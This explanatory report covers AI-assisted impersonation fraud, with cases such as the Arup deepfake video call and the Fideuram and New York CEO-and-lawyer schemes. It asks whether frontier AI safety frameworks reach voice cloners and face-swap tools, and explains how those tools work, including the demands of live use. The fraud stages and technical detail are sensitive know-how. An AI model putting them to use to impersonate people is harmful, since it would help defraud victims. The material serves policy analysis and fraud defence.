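# Voice-cloning and deepfake tools outside the scope of frontier AI frameworks

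## Impersonation fraud and the frameworks for frontier AI

Fortune (2024) reported that in January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee later sent fraudsters HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). The other people on the call were deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not.

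The Arup theft raises the question of whether safety rules written for the most capable general-purpose AI models can apply to this kind of fraud. The companies that build these large models publish policies for keeping them from causing severe harm, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have begun to build on those policies. But the visible AI component of the theft was a synthetic voice and face, and the software that makes these is often small and does little else. Whether the rules can apply depends largely on what the criminals need AI for, so this section examines the crime before the rules.

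### The six steps of an impersonation fraud

Impersonation fraud is theft by posing as a particular person the victim trusts, such as an executive, a lawyer or a grandchild, or as a trusted office, such as a bank's security desk or a tax authority. This definition excludes some related crimes, such as the typical romance scam, in which the fraudster invents a suitor instead of imitating a real person. Research on romance scams is still somewhat relevant, because the fraudster has to keep up a false identity in conversation. The definition also doesn't require AI. A fraudster can pose as a chief executive using only an email address that differs from the real one by a letter.

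A single fraud of this kind has six steps:

1. Researching the target. The fraudster finds out who can move money, whose requests that person will act on, and where to get recordings of the person to be imitated.
2. The pretext. The fraudster invents a reason for the payment, usually one that also explains the hurry and the secrecy, and writes the opening message.
3. The imitation. The fraudster produces whatever makes the victim believe in the false identity: a copied signature block, a familiar voice on the phone, a face on a screen.
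4. The conversation. The fraudster answers questions, talks the victim out of any doubts and gives instructions.
5. The payment. The victim sends the money, or hands over a password or code that lets the fraudster take it.
6. The laundering. The thieves move the money through further accounts, or into cryptocurrency, to hide it from banks and police.

Other researchers divide fraud into different stages. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, draws on British fraud law and past incidents to identify planning, reconnaissance, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling. Falsification is roughly the imitation, and engagement includes both the conversation and the payment. Laundering is not a separate stage. Evasion and scaling describe how a gang keeps a run of frauds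 going, which matters for the total harm but not for how a single theft works.

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) divides an attack into eight stages. Several involve psychological pressure on the victim, and the last includes both the laundering and follow-up demands. Ashraf separates the stage of copying how a person writes, a job for a language model, from "identity synthesis", the making of the voice and the face. This distinction is especially useful for working out which AI does what.

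### Language models, specialised generators and open weights

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers until the program does well on many examples. A language model learns from text and writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. This one operation lets it produce emails, translations, summaries, computer code and the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

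A specialised generator is a model or service that exists mainly to produce speech, images or video. Voice-cloning software, for example, takes a recorded sample of someone speaking and generates new speech in that person's voice. Face-swapping software replaces the face in an image or video, live or recorded, with another person's. A voice cloner can produce excellent speech but be unable to answer questions about the text it reads aloud.

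A general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Large language models are the standard example. Many now also take in and produce images and sound, so they differ from specialised generators more in their range of tasks than in their medium. The EU's AI Act defines the term, and some voice and video models are borderline cases under that definition. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and laws often identify them by the amount of computation used to train them.

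Any of these can also be open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. The developer then cannot see what people do with it or cut off a user. People with some skill can also retrain an open-weight model so that it stops refusing requests. Mai and colleagues asked fourteen language models questions about fraud and cybercrime, including two open-weight models retrained in this way. Across all fourteen, 5.6% of responses were material a criminal could use immediately, compared with 22.5% for the two retrained models.

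### Which steps need which kind of model

The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), a public warning, sorts criminal uses by medium. Under text, it lists writing messages faster, translating them without the mistakes that give foreign fraudsters away, filling out fake social media profiles and running chatbots on fraudulent websites. Under audio, it lists short clips of a "relative" in a crisis who needs money immediately, and under video, it lists live chats with supposed executives or police officers. The warning gives no figures for how common these uses are, so it is better evidence of what criminals use each medium for than of how often they do so.

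The FBI's report for 2025, as summarised by the trade publication PPC Land, describes the same pairing of chatbot and cloned voice. In frauds where an email appears to come from a company's chief executive, a chatbot can write the email and a cloned voice can then back up the request by phone.

A language model could do much of the research, such as working out from public pages who reports to whom, and nearly all the writing that the pretext requires. It can also imitate the boss's prose, which is all the imitation requires if the fraudster communicates only in writing. If the victim expects to hear the boss, the fraudster needs either a gifted mimic or an audio generator. On a video call, the fraudster must also imitate the boss's face.

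The conversation is harder to assign to one kind of tool. A language model can carry it on by email or chat. On a live call, a generator supplies the voice, but the words come from either a human fraudster or a language model whose replies the software turns into speech. The Arup thieves avoided having to converse on the call. *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong Government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024, describes a pre-recorded meeting with no real interaction, after which the fraudster made an excuse, ended the call and continued by instant message.

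The best evidence on whether criminals would trust a language model with the conversation comes from romance-baiting, a related crime in which gangs build a false relationship over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) interviewed insiders from such gangs and tested an automated agent that tried to win the trust of volunteers over WhatsApp. It concluded that gangs were very likely to automate the trust-building. But the insiders said senior specialists take over for the final extraction of money, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work, and the researchers expected people to keep that job. This forecast is based on what gangs would risk handing to a machine, not on a measured limit of the models, so it may not hold for a fraud that lasts one afternoon and has much less invested in it.

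Neither kind of model is essential to the payment or the laundering. The victim makes the transfer through an ordinary bank, and the thieves need accounts to receive it. AI might help in minor ways. The FBI mentions forged driving licences among the uses of image generators, and a forged licence could help someone open an account. But the thieves still have to get the accounts, and the people who run them, by other means.

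Impersonation fraud requires an audio or video generator only to produce a convincing voice or face, and no step requires a language model, since people can write their own emails. The tools criminals used in a given case are usually unknown. Mai and colleagues point out that incident reports rarely specify the AI model, so claims about language models in particular thefts tend to describe what the models could have done.

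### What a frontier framework is

A frontier framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its frontier models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies give these policies different titles, such as "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" and "frontier safety framework".

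METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks, and the first ones appeared in late 2023. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework soon afterwards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's law SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also supply one.

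A framework is organised by hazard categories, which are classes of harm, such as cyber offence, that the developer undertakes to assess. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, found an emerging consensus around chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems. Fraud is not on that list because the frameworks aim at harm on a catastrophic scale.

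Within each category, the developer first traces how someone could use the model to cause the harm, which is called threat modelling. It then picks an ability that this route depends on, sets a threshold at which that ability would make the model dangerous without extra protection, and tests the model. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer must add safeguards, typically tighter security against theft of the parameters and restrictions on what users can get the model to do. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as an "if-then" structure. A further threshold is used to decide whether the risk that remains with the safeguards working is low enough to release the model or continue training it. METR's survey found that nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development.

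The arrangement lets a company plan for dangers that do not exist yet without adding expensive protections to weak models. But it works only if the developer chooses the right categories and tests honestly for the right abilities.

OpenAI went through the whole sequence in 2026. Its framework has two thresholds in each category. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release. A model is "Critical" if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and the safeguards must then be in place during development too. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI ran more tests, and on September 1 its *Path to Astra*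 concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold because, given suitable tools and access, it could discover new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response.

Under these frameworks, each developer tests its own model. Suppose a fraudster clones a finance director's voice with a speech generator from a company that has no framework, or with an open-weight program on a laptop. Nobody has tested that generator against a threshold, and no safeguard takes effect, however carefully OpenAI tests Astra. If a frontier model wrote the fraudster's emails, its developer's framework could in principle apply to that part of the crime, but only if the framework's hazard categories covered fraud.

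Even when a framework covers a model and a harm, its commitments can be vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best score was 34% and the median 18%. They found thresholds that depend on words like "severe" with no method for measuring severity, and phrases such as "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development.

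Developers also revise their frameworks. Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the company dropped this promise in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, arguing that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin 2026) reported in August that OpenAI is revising its framework too. Revisions can also change which hazards a framework covers. In February, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its categories and added sabotage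 by AI systems in high-stakes settings. Developers could likewise choose to add fraud, which today's lists omit.

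## The Arup theft and later cases

Adding fraud to the frameworks would help only if thieves used the models that the frameworks cover. Police statements, prosecutors' allegations and press reports describe several impersonation frauds in enough detail to trace them from the first message to the bank accounts. None of these sources names an AI product, but some show whether the thieves played a recording or imitated someone live, and a few show who spoke.

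### Arup and the recorded meeting

The Arup theft began in mid-January 2024, when an employee in the Hong Kong finance department received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The message was about a transaction that the company supposedly had to make in secret, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside.

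The thieves had already found YouTube video and audio of the people they meant to imitate, Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent of police, told reporters, according to Hong Kong Free Press. They also knew whom to approach in the finance department, though the police did not explain how in any of their statements.

The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* gives the fullest description of the video meeting. The victim was invited to an encrypted call with four to six staff. The "chief financial officer" spent most of the call giving investment instructions, then ended it in a hurry. Chan said the thieves had recorded the videos beforehand and there was no dialogue with the victim.

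Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the police cybercrime bureau, offered an explanation in The Standard for how a recording could pass for a meeting. He said employees generally don't interrupt their bosses, and fraudsters posing as bosses say they are swamped and leave as soon as they have given their instructions, so the victim never gets to ask for details. The pretext of a busy senior boss sworn to secrecy made up for the recording's inability to hold a conversation.

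After the call, the thieves sent their payment instructions by instant message. The police statements do not show whether they wrote these messages themselves or with a chatbot's help. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five local bank accounts within a week, and discovered the fraud when he checked with the head office in Britain. The police received a report on January 29. Public reports do not trace the money beyond those five accounts, so how it was laundered is unknown. The police had made no arrests by early February, and in June the Hong Kong Government told the legislature that the police were still investigating.

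Some of the fakes may not have been recordings. The Standard reported that the thieves also held "one-to-one" video calls with Hong Kong staff and told other employees to attend the meeting. Kong, in *‘Everyone looked real’*, likewise wrote that several employees were taken in and that there was more than one video call. Baron Chan's statement that the thieves recorded the videos in advance seems to cover all the calls, but the Government's later account describes only the group meeting. The thieves could therefore have used a live fake in one of the smaller calls, though no police statement describes one.

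Arup's account fits the police version. A spokesperson confirmed that the thieves used fake voices and images, but said they had not compromised any internal systems. Rob Greig, the company's chief information officer, called the theft "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). Social engineering means manipulating people instead of breaking into computers.

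Greig was curious afterwards and tried to make a real-time deepfake of himself. It took him about 45 minutes with open-source software, and he did not find the result particularly convincing. His experiment is sometimes relevant to claims about how easy deepfakes are to make, but it is weak evidence about the theft. He attempted a live imitation, which is harder than the recording the police described, and thieves with more time and practice could presumably have done better.

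Many retellings still present the Arup fakes as live. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026), a survey of more than 70 publications, describes Zoom-style meetings in which the person on the other side blinked, smiled and spoke in a familiar voice. It concludes that criminals can fake "liveness cues", the signs that a real person is present and responding. But according to the police account, nobody on the call responded to the victim, which supports only the narrower conclusion that a recording can fool an employee who has no opportunity to test it.

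Whether the imitation was recorded or live affects what an employee could have done. The Hong Kong police advise people to ask a suspicious caller to turn their head and to answer questions that check their identity. A recording fails both tests. A live imitation might pass them, though its success with the questions would depend more on the fraudster's knowledge than on the software.

Someone used the recorded method again in Hong Kong four months later. On May 20, 2024, an employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from a supposed chief financial officer, again at a head office in Britain. In a video meeting that lasted nearly 30 minutes, the supposed officer told the employee to send nearly HK$4 million to a local account. The police believe that the fraudster altered public videos and played them during the call. The Government's account doesn't describe what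 the employee said or whether the fraudster used typed messages to fill the gaps, so it is unclear how the recording went unnoticed for so long.

### A live face on a video call

The clearest allegation of a live imitation comes from a fraud case in which the impostor had to get through an interview. In April 2026, US authorities took into custody three former senior managers of Telekom Malaysia's American subsidiary. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Personnel At Telecommunications Company Charged With Multimillion Dollar Fraud* (2026) sets out the charges, which no court has yet tested. Prosecutors allege that the managers stole more than $20 million through four connected schemes, one involving the salaries of people who no longer worked there.

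An employee left the subsidiary in 2020. According to prosecutors, the managers did not record his departure, and from August 2020 to May 2025 they had his monthly salary paid into a bank account they controlled. When they later recorded that he had left, the human resources department in Malaysia asked for an exit interview, so the managers recruited someone to pose as him. When human resources then asked for a video call, the managers allegedly arranged for the impostor to appear with the former employee's face, using what prosecutors call "an artificial intelligence program".

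Most of the six steps needed no AI in this case. The managers didn't have to research the company because they ran part of it, and the pretext was a real personnel process. The payments had gone on for almost five years before anyone needed a face swap to look like the missing man, and its purpose was to stop the company from discovering the theft. The impostor presumably answered the interviewer's questions himself, since prosecutors describe a program that changed his face but mention nothing that supplied his words.

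Prosecutors do not use the word "live", but an exit interview on a video call would be hard to conduct with a recording. They have not described how long the call lasted, how good the swap looked or how well the interviewer knew the former employee. Familiarity matters because a poor likeness may be enough to fool someone in another country who has seen only a staff photograph. The allegation is evidence that a live face swap was usable in one fraud by 2025, but weaker evidence that a swap could fool a close colleague.

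An earlier Hong Kong case may also have involved live imitation. In August 2023, police arrested nine people suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply online for loans from finance companies. The applications ran from September 2022 to July 2023 and involved HK$200,000. The Hong Kong Government described this as the first AI face-swapping case its police had solved, but did not say whether the gang swapped faces live or submitted altered recordings.

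### The chief executive and the lawyer

Other thieves have posed first as a chief executive asking for help with a confidential deal, then as a lawyer confirming it. Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, lost €95 million this way. The details come from two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which followed a report in the newspaper Corriere della Sera. Both banks declined to comment.

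In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. It asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller, apparently a senior partner at a prominent law firm, then confirmed the instruction by phone. The sources said the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Molesini then told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

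The Reuters story describes a cloned voice only for the lawyer, although a summary line above it on one news site refers to voice cloning of both the chief executive and the lawyer. As far as the sources described it, the imitation of Messina was a written message, which a person could have composed without AI. The sources did not say whether the lawyer's voice was live or recorded, what software produced it, or whether Molesini knew the real lawyer well enough to recognise his voice.

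Fideuram noticed irregularities quickly and alerted banks and authorities abroad. Reuters' sources said roughly €53 million had been recovered and about €36 million was still missing. That leaves €6 million of the stolen €95 million unexplained, and rounding could account for only a small part of it. The sources said the untraced money had passed through a network of foreign accounts and into cryptocurrency. Milan prosecutors are investigating a foreign national who lives outside Europe, and neither Molesini nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation.

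In a theft in Italy the previous year, fraudsters used AI to imitate a single voice, that of a government minister, and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad. Reuters reported that the money was later recovered but did not explain how anyone had identified the voice as synthetic.

Prosecutors in New York have described a larger scheme that also paired a fake executive with a fake lawyer. On November 5, 2026, they unsealed an indictment accusing Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of taking part in the scheme, which they say stole about $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026. All three were awaiting extradition when prosecutors announced the charges. Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges, Heaton (2026) reported in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*.

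The group allegedly used a fairly consistent method. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story, it targeted thousands of companies and often approached their accounting departments. An employee would get an email from a supposed chief executive asking for help with a confidential transaction. In a follow-up phone or video call, the group allegedly used AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes his image. The supposed executive then referred the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, whom the group also impersonated, for payment instructions.

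Prosecutors listed losses for six victims, including $11,578,474 from a British financial technology company and $4,829,580 from a Missouri hospital system, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* (2026). The six losses come to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. The money went to accounts in the United States, Europe, Asia and the Middle East before the group converted it to cryptocurrency. Prosecutors accuse Hazan and Sheetrit of laundering the proceeds and quote Hazan boasting that he had been in that business since 1994. If the boast is true, his part of the operation relied on skills and contacts that long predate generative AI.

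The charges are much less specific about the software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) attributes the imitations to "super intelligence", or "SI". In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system that far exceeds human ability across nearly every kind of task. The alleged method didn't require such a system, since software that only copies voices and faces could have produced the imitations prosecutors describe. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a summary of the full release, found that the release names no tool and does not explain how the imitation worked. The news reports on the indictment don't name one either. The term "super intelligence" is therefore not evidence that the group used a frontier model.

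The evidence about who spoke to the victims is better. Prosecutors say that Soall mainly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", which included language meant to discourage employees from discussing the calls with colleagues. If this is accurate, a person spoke to the victims and had prepared what to say. A language model could have helped draft the script or the emails, but prosecutors have not alleged that.

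Prosecutors allege that the group also used AI to imitate the lawyers. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, wrote that its members made themselves look and sound like the lawyers, and the Associated Press also reported the accusation. Neither explained what part the software played when Soall performed from a script. If he used it, it probably had to change his voice as he spoke, because an employee hearing payment instructions from a lawyer is likely to ask questions. Prosecutors have not said whether the executives' voices were live or recorded.

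Heaton, who works for a British technology advisory firm, argues that the second voice was meant to stop anyone checking the first. This seems right, and it also suggests that the lawyer was easier to fake. Most accounts staff have never heard a particular partner at an international law firm speak, so they can't tell an excellent clone from a confident stranger with the right accent. A group might therefore clone the chief executive's voice and have someone play the lawyer. At Fideuram the fraudsters apparently did the reverse, using a written message for the executive and a cloned voice for the lawyer.

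### Two voice frauds from before ChatGPT

Two thefts often cited as early deepfake frauds took place before OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made capable chatbots widely available. In 2019, someone posing as the head of a British energy company's parent company phoned a senior executive at the British company and asked for an urgent payment to a Hungarian supplier. The company lost €220,000 (US$243,000), according to the British website GMAL. Erukude and colleagues add that the imitated man was German and that the money went on from Hungary to Mexico.

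The second theft, in 2020, was far larger. A branch manager in Hong Kong took a call from someone who sounded like a company director, and authorised transfers of US$35 million. Erukude and colleagues report 17 transfers and forged emails that supported the call. According to GMAL, the caller told the manager to work with a fictional lawyer, much like the supposed lawyers at Fideuram and in the New York indictment. The two accounts differ on the victim, which was a bank from the United Arab Emirates according to Erukude and colleagues and a Japanese company according to GMAL.

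Both sources state that the voices in these thefts were AI-generated, but neither describes a recording of the calls or a forensic test. The victims believed they recognised a voice, but this is weak evidence of AI because a good mimic could also have fooled them over the phone. One or both thefts may have involved no AI.

Doubt about whether the voices were synthetic makes only a limited difference to assessing the role of chatbots, because the thieves in the 2020 case produced their emails and cover story without ChatGPT either way. They used either a specialised voice generator or a human mimic, along with forged emails and a fictitious lawyer, and took about US$9 million more than the Arup thieves did.

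## How voice cloning and face swapping work

Voice-cloning software can imitate someone from a few seconds of recorded speech. It uses one of two methods, which require very different things of the fraudster.

### Text-to-speech cloning and voice conversion

In text-to-speech cloning, the user supplies a text and a short recording of someone's voice, and the software generates speech from the text in that voice. In voice conversion, one person speaks and the software changes the voice to another person's while keeping the words. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) uses "voice cloning" only for the text-based method, but both methods copy a particular person's voice.

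A text-to-speech cloner has three jobs to do. At Google, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, gave each job to a separately trained neural network:

1. The speaker encoder turns the sample into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a speaker embedding. No single number has a plain meaning such as "hoarse", but two recordings of the same person produce similar lists, and recordings of different people produce less similar ones.
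2. The synthesis network takes the text and the embedding and predicts a spectrogram, which is a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. This step settles the pronunciation, rhythm and intonation.
3. The vocoder turns the spectrogram into a waveform, the sequence of values that a loudspeaker can play.

If *E*, *G* and *V* stand for the three networks, the finished speech is *V*(*G*(text, *E*(sample))). A system of this type uses the sample only to compute the embedding, *E*(sample), so it can copy only the features of a person's voice that the embedding records.

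Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. One network extracts what the speaker is saying, and another component tracks the pitch. The system combines both with the embedding of the person it is imitating, and a vocoder produces the sound. According to Sun and colleagues, conversion usually carries over a voice's timbre (the quality that distinguishes two people singing the same note) and average intonation, but does not reliably carry over an accent.

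The performer matters more in voice conversion than in text-to-speech cloning. If Jacob Soall used software while playing British lawyers, it was probably a voice converter, and he may have had to supply most of any British accent himself.

### Why a few seconds of speech are enough

Before neural networks, anyone who wanted to synthesise a particular voice had to build a large database of that person's speech. A recording of a few seconds can't directly replace such a database because it doesn't contain every sound in the language, let alone each one at different pitches and in different moods.

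A modern voice cloner fills the gaps in a sample with what it has learned from other people's voices. The features of a voice tend to go together. Someone with a long vocal tract, for example, has lower resonances in every vowel, so a few vowels give a fair idea of the others. A model trained on thousands of speakers learns these patterns and uses the sample only to place the new voice among those it can already produce. Engineers call this "zero-shot" cloning because the model needs no further training to copy the new person.

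Jia and colleagues trained their speaker encoder on speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. To do this, the encoder had to preserve whatever distinguishes one speaker from another and ignore the words and background noise. The training recordings could be noisy and needed no transcripts, which made it practical to use thousands of speakers. The researchers found that training on a large and diverse set of speakers was important for copying voices that were not in the training data.

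Training sets have since become very large. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), written by the voice cloner's developers, puts the model's training data at more than five million hours of speech, or about 570 years.

A cloned voice is still partly a guess. Sun and colleagues explain that models trained to minimise their average error tend to drift towards the average speaker, so a clone can sound fully human and still lack some of the person's peculiarities. Current systems also rarely model habits such as a creaky voice or a drawn-out last syllable explicitly. A husband or wife might notice that these habits are missing, even if a stranger wouldn't.

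### Speech generators built as language models

Many newer speech generators replace the spectrogram with audio tokens, which are similar to the pieces of text, also called tokens, that a language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary. Raw sound has no such vocabulary and contains far too many values, with 44,100 per second in high-quality audio. A neural codec, a network that compresses and reconstructs sound, can solve both problems by turning speech into a much shorter sequence of audio tokens.

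A language model can then generate speech the same way it generates text. At each step it estimates the probability of every possible next audio token, given the text, the voice sample and the audio tokens so far. It picks one and repeats, and the codec turns the finished sequence into sound.

A second way to clone a voice is to give the model the sample as the start of a recording and have it continue with the new words. A speaker's voice rarely changes partway through a recording, so the most likely continuation is in the same voice. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri et al., 2026) credits VALL-E, a 2023 Microsoft model, with pioneering this approach.

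Some systems offer both methods. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-TTS with a sample to continue and with a speaker embedding, on material that included meetings, emotional speech and air-traffic control. Continuing a sample could copy timbre more closely, but using an embedding copied timing better, so neither method was best overall. They also found that human listeners and automatic measures ranked the cloners in the study differently. A developer's benchmark score is therefore an uncertain guide to whether a clone would convince people.

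Language models that predict audio tokens now dominate open-source speech generation, according to *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). Other generators start from random noise and refine a whole stretch of speech at once.

The language models inside speech generators can be very small. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, November 2026) describes a voice cloner with 886 million parameters, of which only 100 million are active for each token. The largest open-weight text models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The cloner's codec represents a second of audio in 15 frames, so each frame stands for 2,940 of the original values. The model can run in real time on a laptop or smartphone, and its developers released the weights.

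A speech generator and a chatbot can share an architecture and still be very different products. Training on speech teaches a model how a sentence should sound in a given voice, but not how to plan a fraud or answer an accountant's questions. Whether a speech generator legally counts as a general-purpose model is a separate question that depends on factors such as its range of tasks and its training compute.

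### Face swaps, lip-syncing and avatars

Face-swapping software has developed much as voice cloning has. Older programs needed extensive training on each person, while newer ones rely on earlier training on many other people.

The older type of face swap, which gave deepfakes their name in about 2017, uses two kinds of network. An encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short code, and a decoder redraws the face from that code. To put Bob's face on Alice, the software trains one encoder on pictures of both people and a separate decoder for each person. Because both decoders depend on the same encoder, its code mostly represents features that vary in both sets of pictures, such as expression, head angle and lighting. Each decoder learns what its person looks like. To make the swap, the software encodes a frame of Alice and decodes it with Bob's decoder, which draws Bob's face with Alice's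 expression. It then blends the new face into the frame.

This method needs many pictures of both people and must be trained again for each pair. Newer methods can work from a single photograph. A face-recognition network turns the photograph into an identity embedding, the visual counterpart of a speaker embedding. A generator trained on many people's faces then combines this identity with the expression and head angle in each frame of the performer's video.

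The generator has to fill in whatever the photograph doesn't show, such as the person's profile or teeth. This is one reason it can help to ask a suspicious caller to turn their head, as the Hong Kong police advise, although a realistic enough result would pass the test.

Lip-syncing changes much less of the picture. A network learns from recordings of people talking which mouth shapes accompany which sounds, then redraws the mouth in a real video to fit a new soundtrack. The rest of the video is unchanged, so the software has less to get wrong, but the gestures may not suit the new words. Lip-syncing is a narrow form of facial reenactment, which Xavier (2025), in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, distinguishes from face swapping because it alters a face's expression or speech but not its identity. Either lip-syncing or face swapping could explain the altered public videos in the Hong Kong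 trading-company case, but the police did not specify the method.

Avatar generation produces an entire video from a photograph or short clip of a person, adding lip movements, blinks and head movements to match a text or soundtrack. It gives the user the most freedom because no existing footage has to be matched to the speech, but the software must also generate the most new imagery.

Voice cloning and face swapping mostly rely on two kinds of generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs one network that makes pictures with another that is trained to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffusion models have overtaken GANs on many image and video tasks.

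The voice and the picture often come from separate programs. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of multilingual fakes for testing detectors, combines speech from four voice cloners with the output of video generators. Faking a colleague on a video call may therefore require two or more specialised generators but no general-purpose model.

### What live use demands

A video call usually runs at 25 or 30 frames a second, so a live face swap has to produce a new frame every 33 to 40 milliseconds. For each frame, the software must find the performer's face, generate the replacement and blend it in. A powerful consumer graphics card can run a fast face swap at this speed. Diffusion-based avatars are harder to run live because the model normally makes several passes over the picture, though developers have been reducing the number of passes.

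Delay is the main difficulty with live voice conversion. Telephone engineers generally try to keep the one-way delay on a call below about 150 milliseconds, and with much longer delays people start talking over each other. The network accounts for part of that delay. The converter adds more because it has to wait for a little speech to arrive, since the right way to render a sound depends on the sounds around it. Waiting longer usually improves quality but makes the pauses more noticeable. If there is also a live face swap, the sound and the lips have to stay in sync.

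A text-to-speech cloner doesn't have to wait for someone to speak, but it needs text. On a live call, someone would have to type each reply while the victim waited, unless a language model wrote it. A human fraudster who wants to talk freely is therefore more likely to use voice conversion. Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to generating speech quickly, as Clark and colleagues showed with a model small enough for a smartphone.

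A recorded clip avoids nearly all of these difficulties. Its maker can spend hours on one minute of video, use slower models that process a whole sentence at once, and throw away failed attempts. But a recording, like those used in the Arup meeting, can't answer questions.

### Tests of whether people can tell

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), published in *Scientific Reports*, is the best-known test of cloned voices. The researchers used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from two short recordings of each, then ran two experiments with different listeners.

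In the first, 304 people who were not told that some clips were AI-generated heard pairs of clips and judged whether both came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for clips of two different people with similar voices.

In the second experiment, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones; guessing would have given 50%. The first experiment is closer to what happens in a fraud, because a victim answering the phone is more likely to wonder who is calling than whether the caller is a machine.

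In Britain, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners were even worse at detecting clones. The researchers cloned the voices of 40 speakers, each from about four minutes of recordings, and played the clones and real voices to 50 listeners. The listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their average d′ score was 0.10. This measure converts the rates at which a listener labels real voices and clones as human to a standard scale, then subtracts the second from the first, so zero means the listener can't tell them apart. Listeners also rated the clones about as trustworthy as the real speakers.

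Two details limit how far this result extends. The researchers edited out breaths and hesitations from both the real and cloned clips, which removed cues that listeners might otherwise use. Listeners also judged the same real recordings differently depending on the fakes in the test, labelling 81% of them as human when the fakes were stock synthetic voices, which are easier to spot, but only 62% when the fakes were clones.

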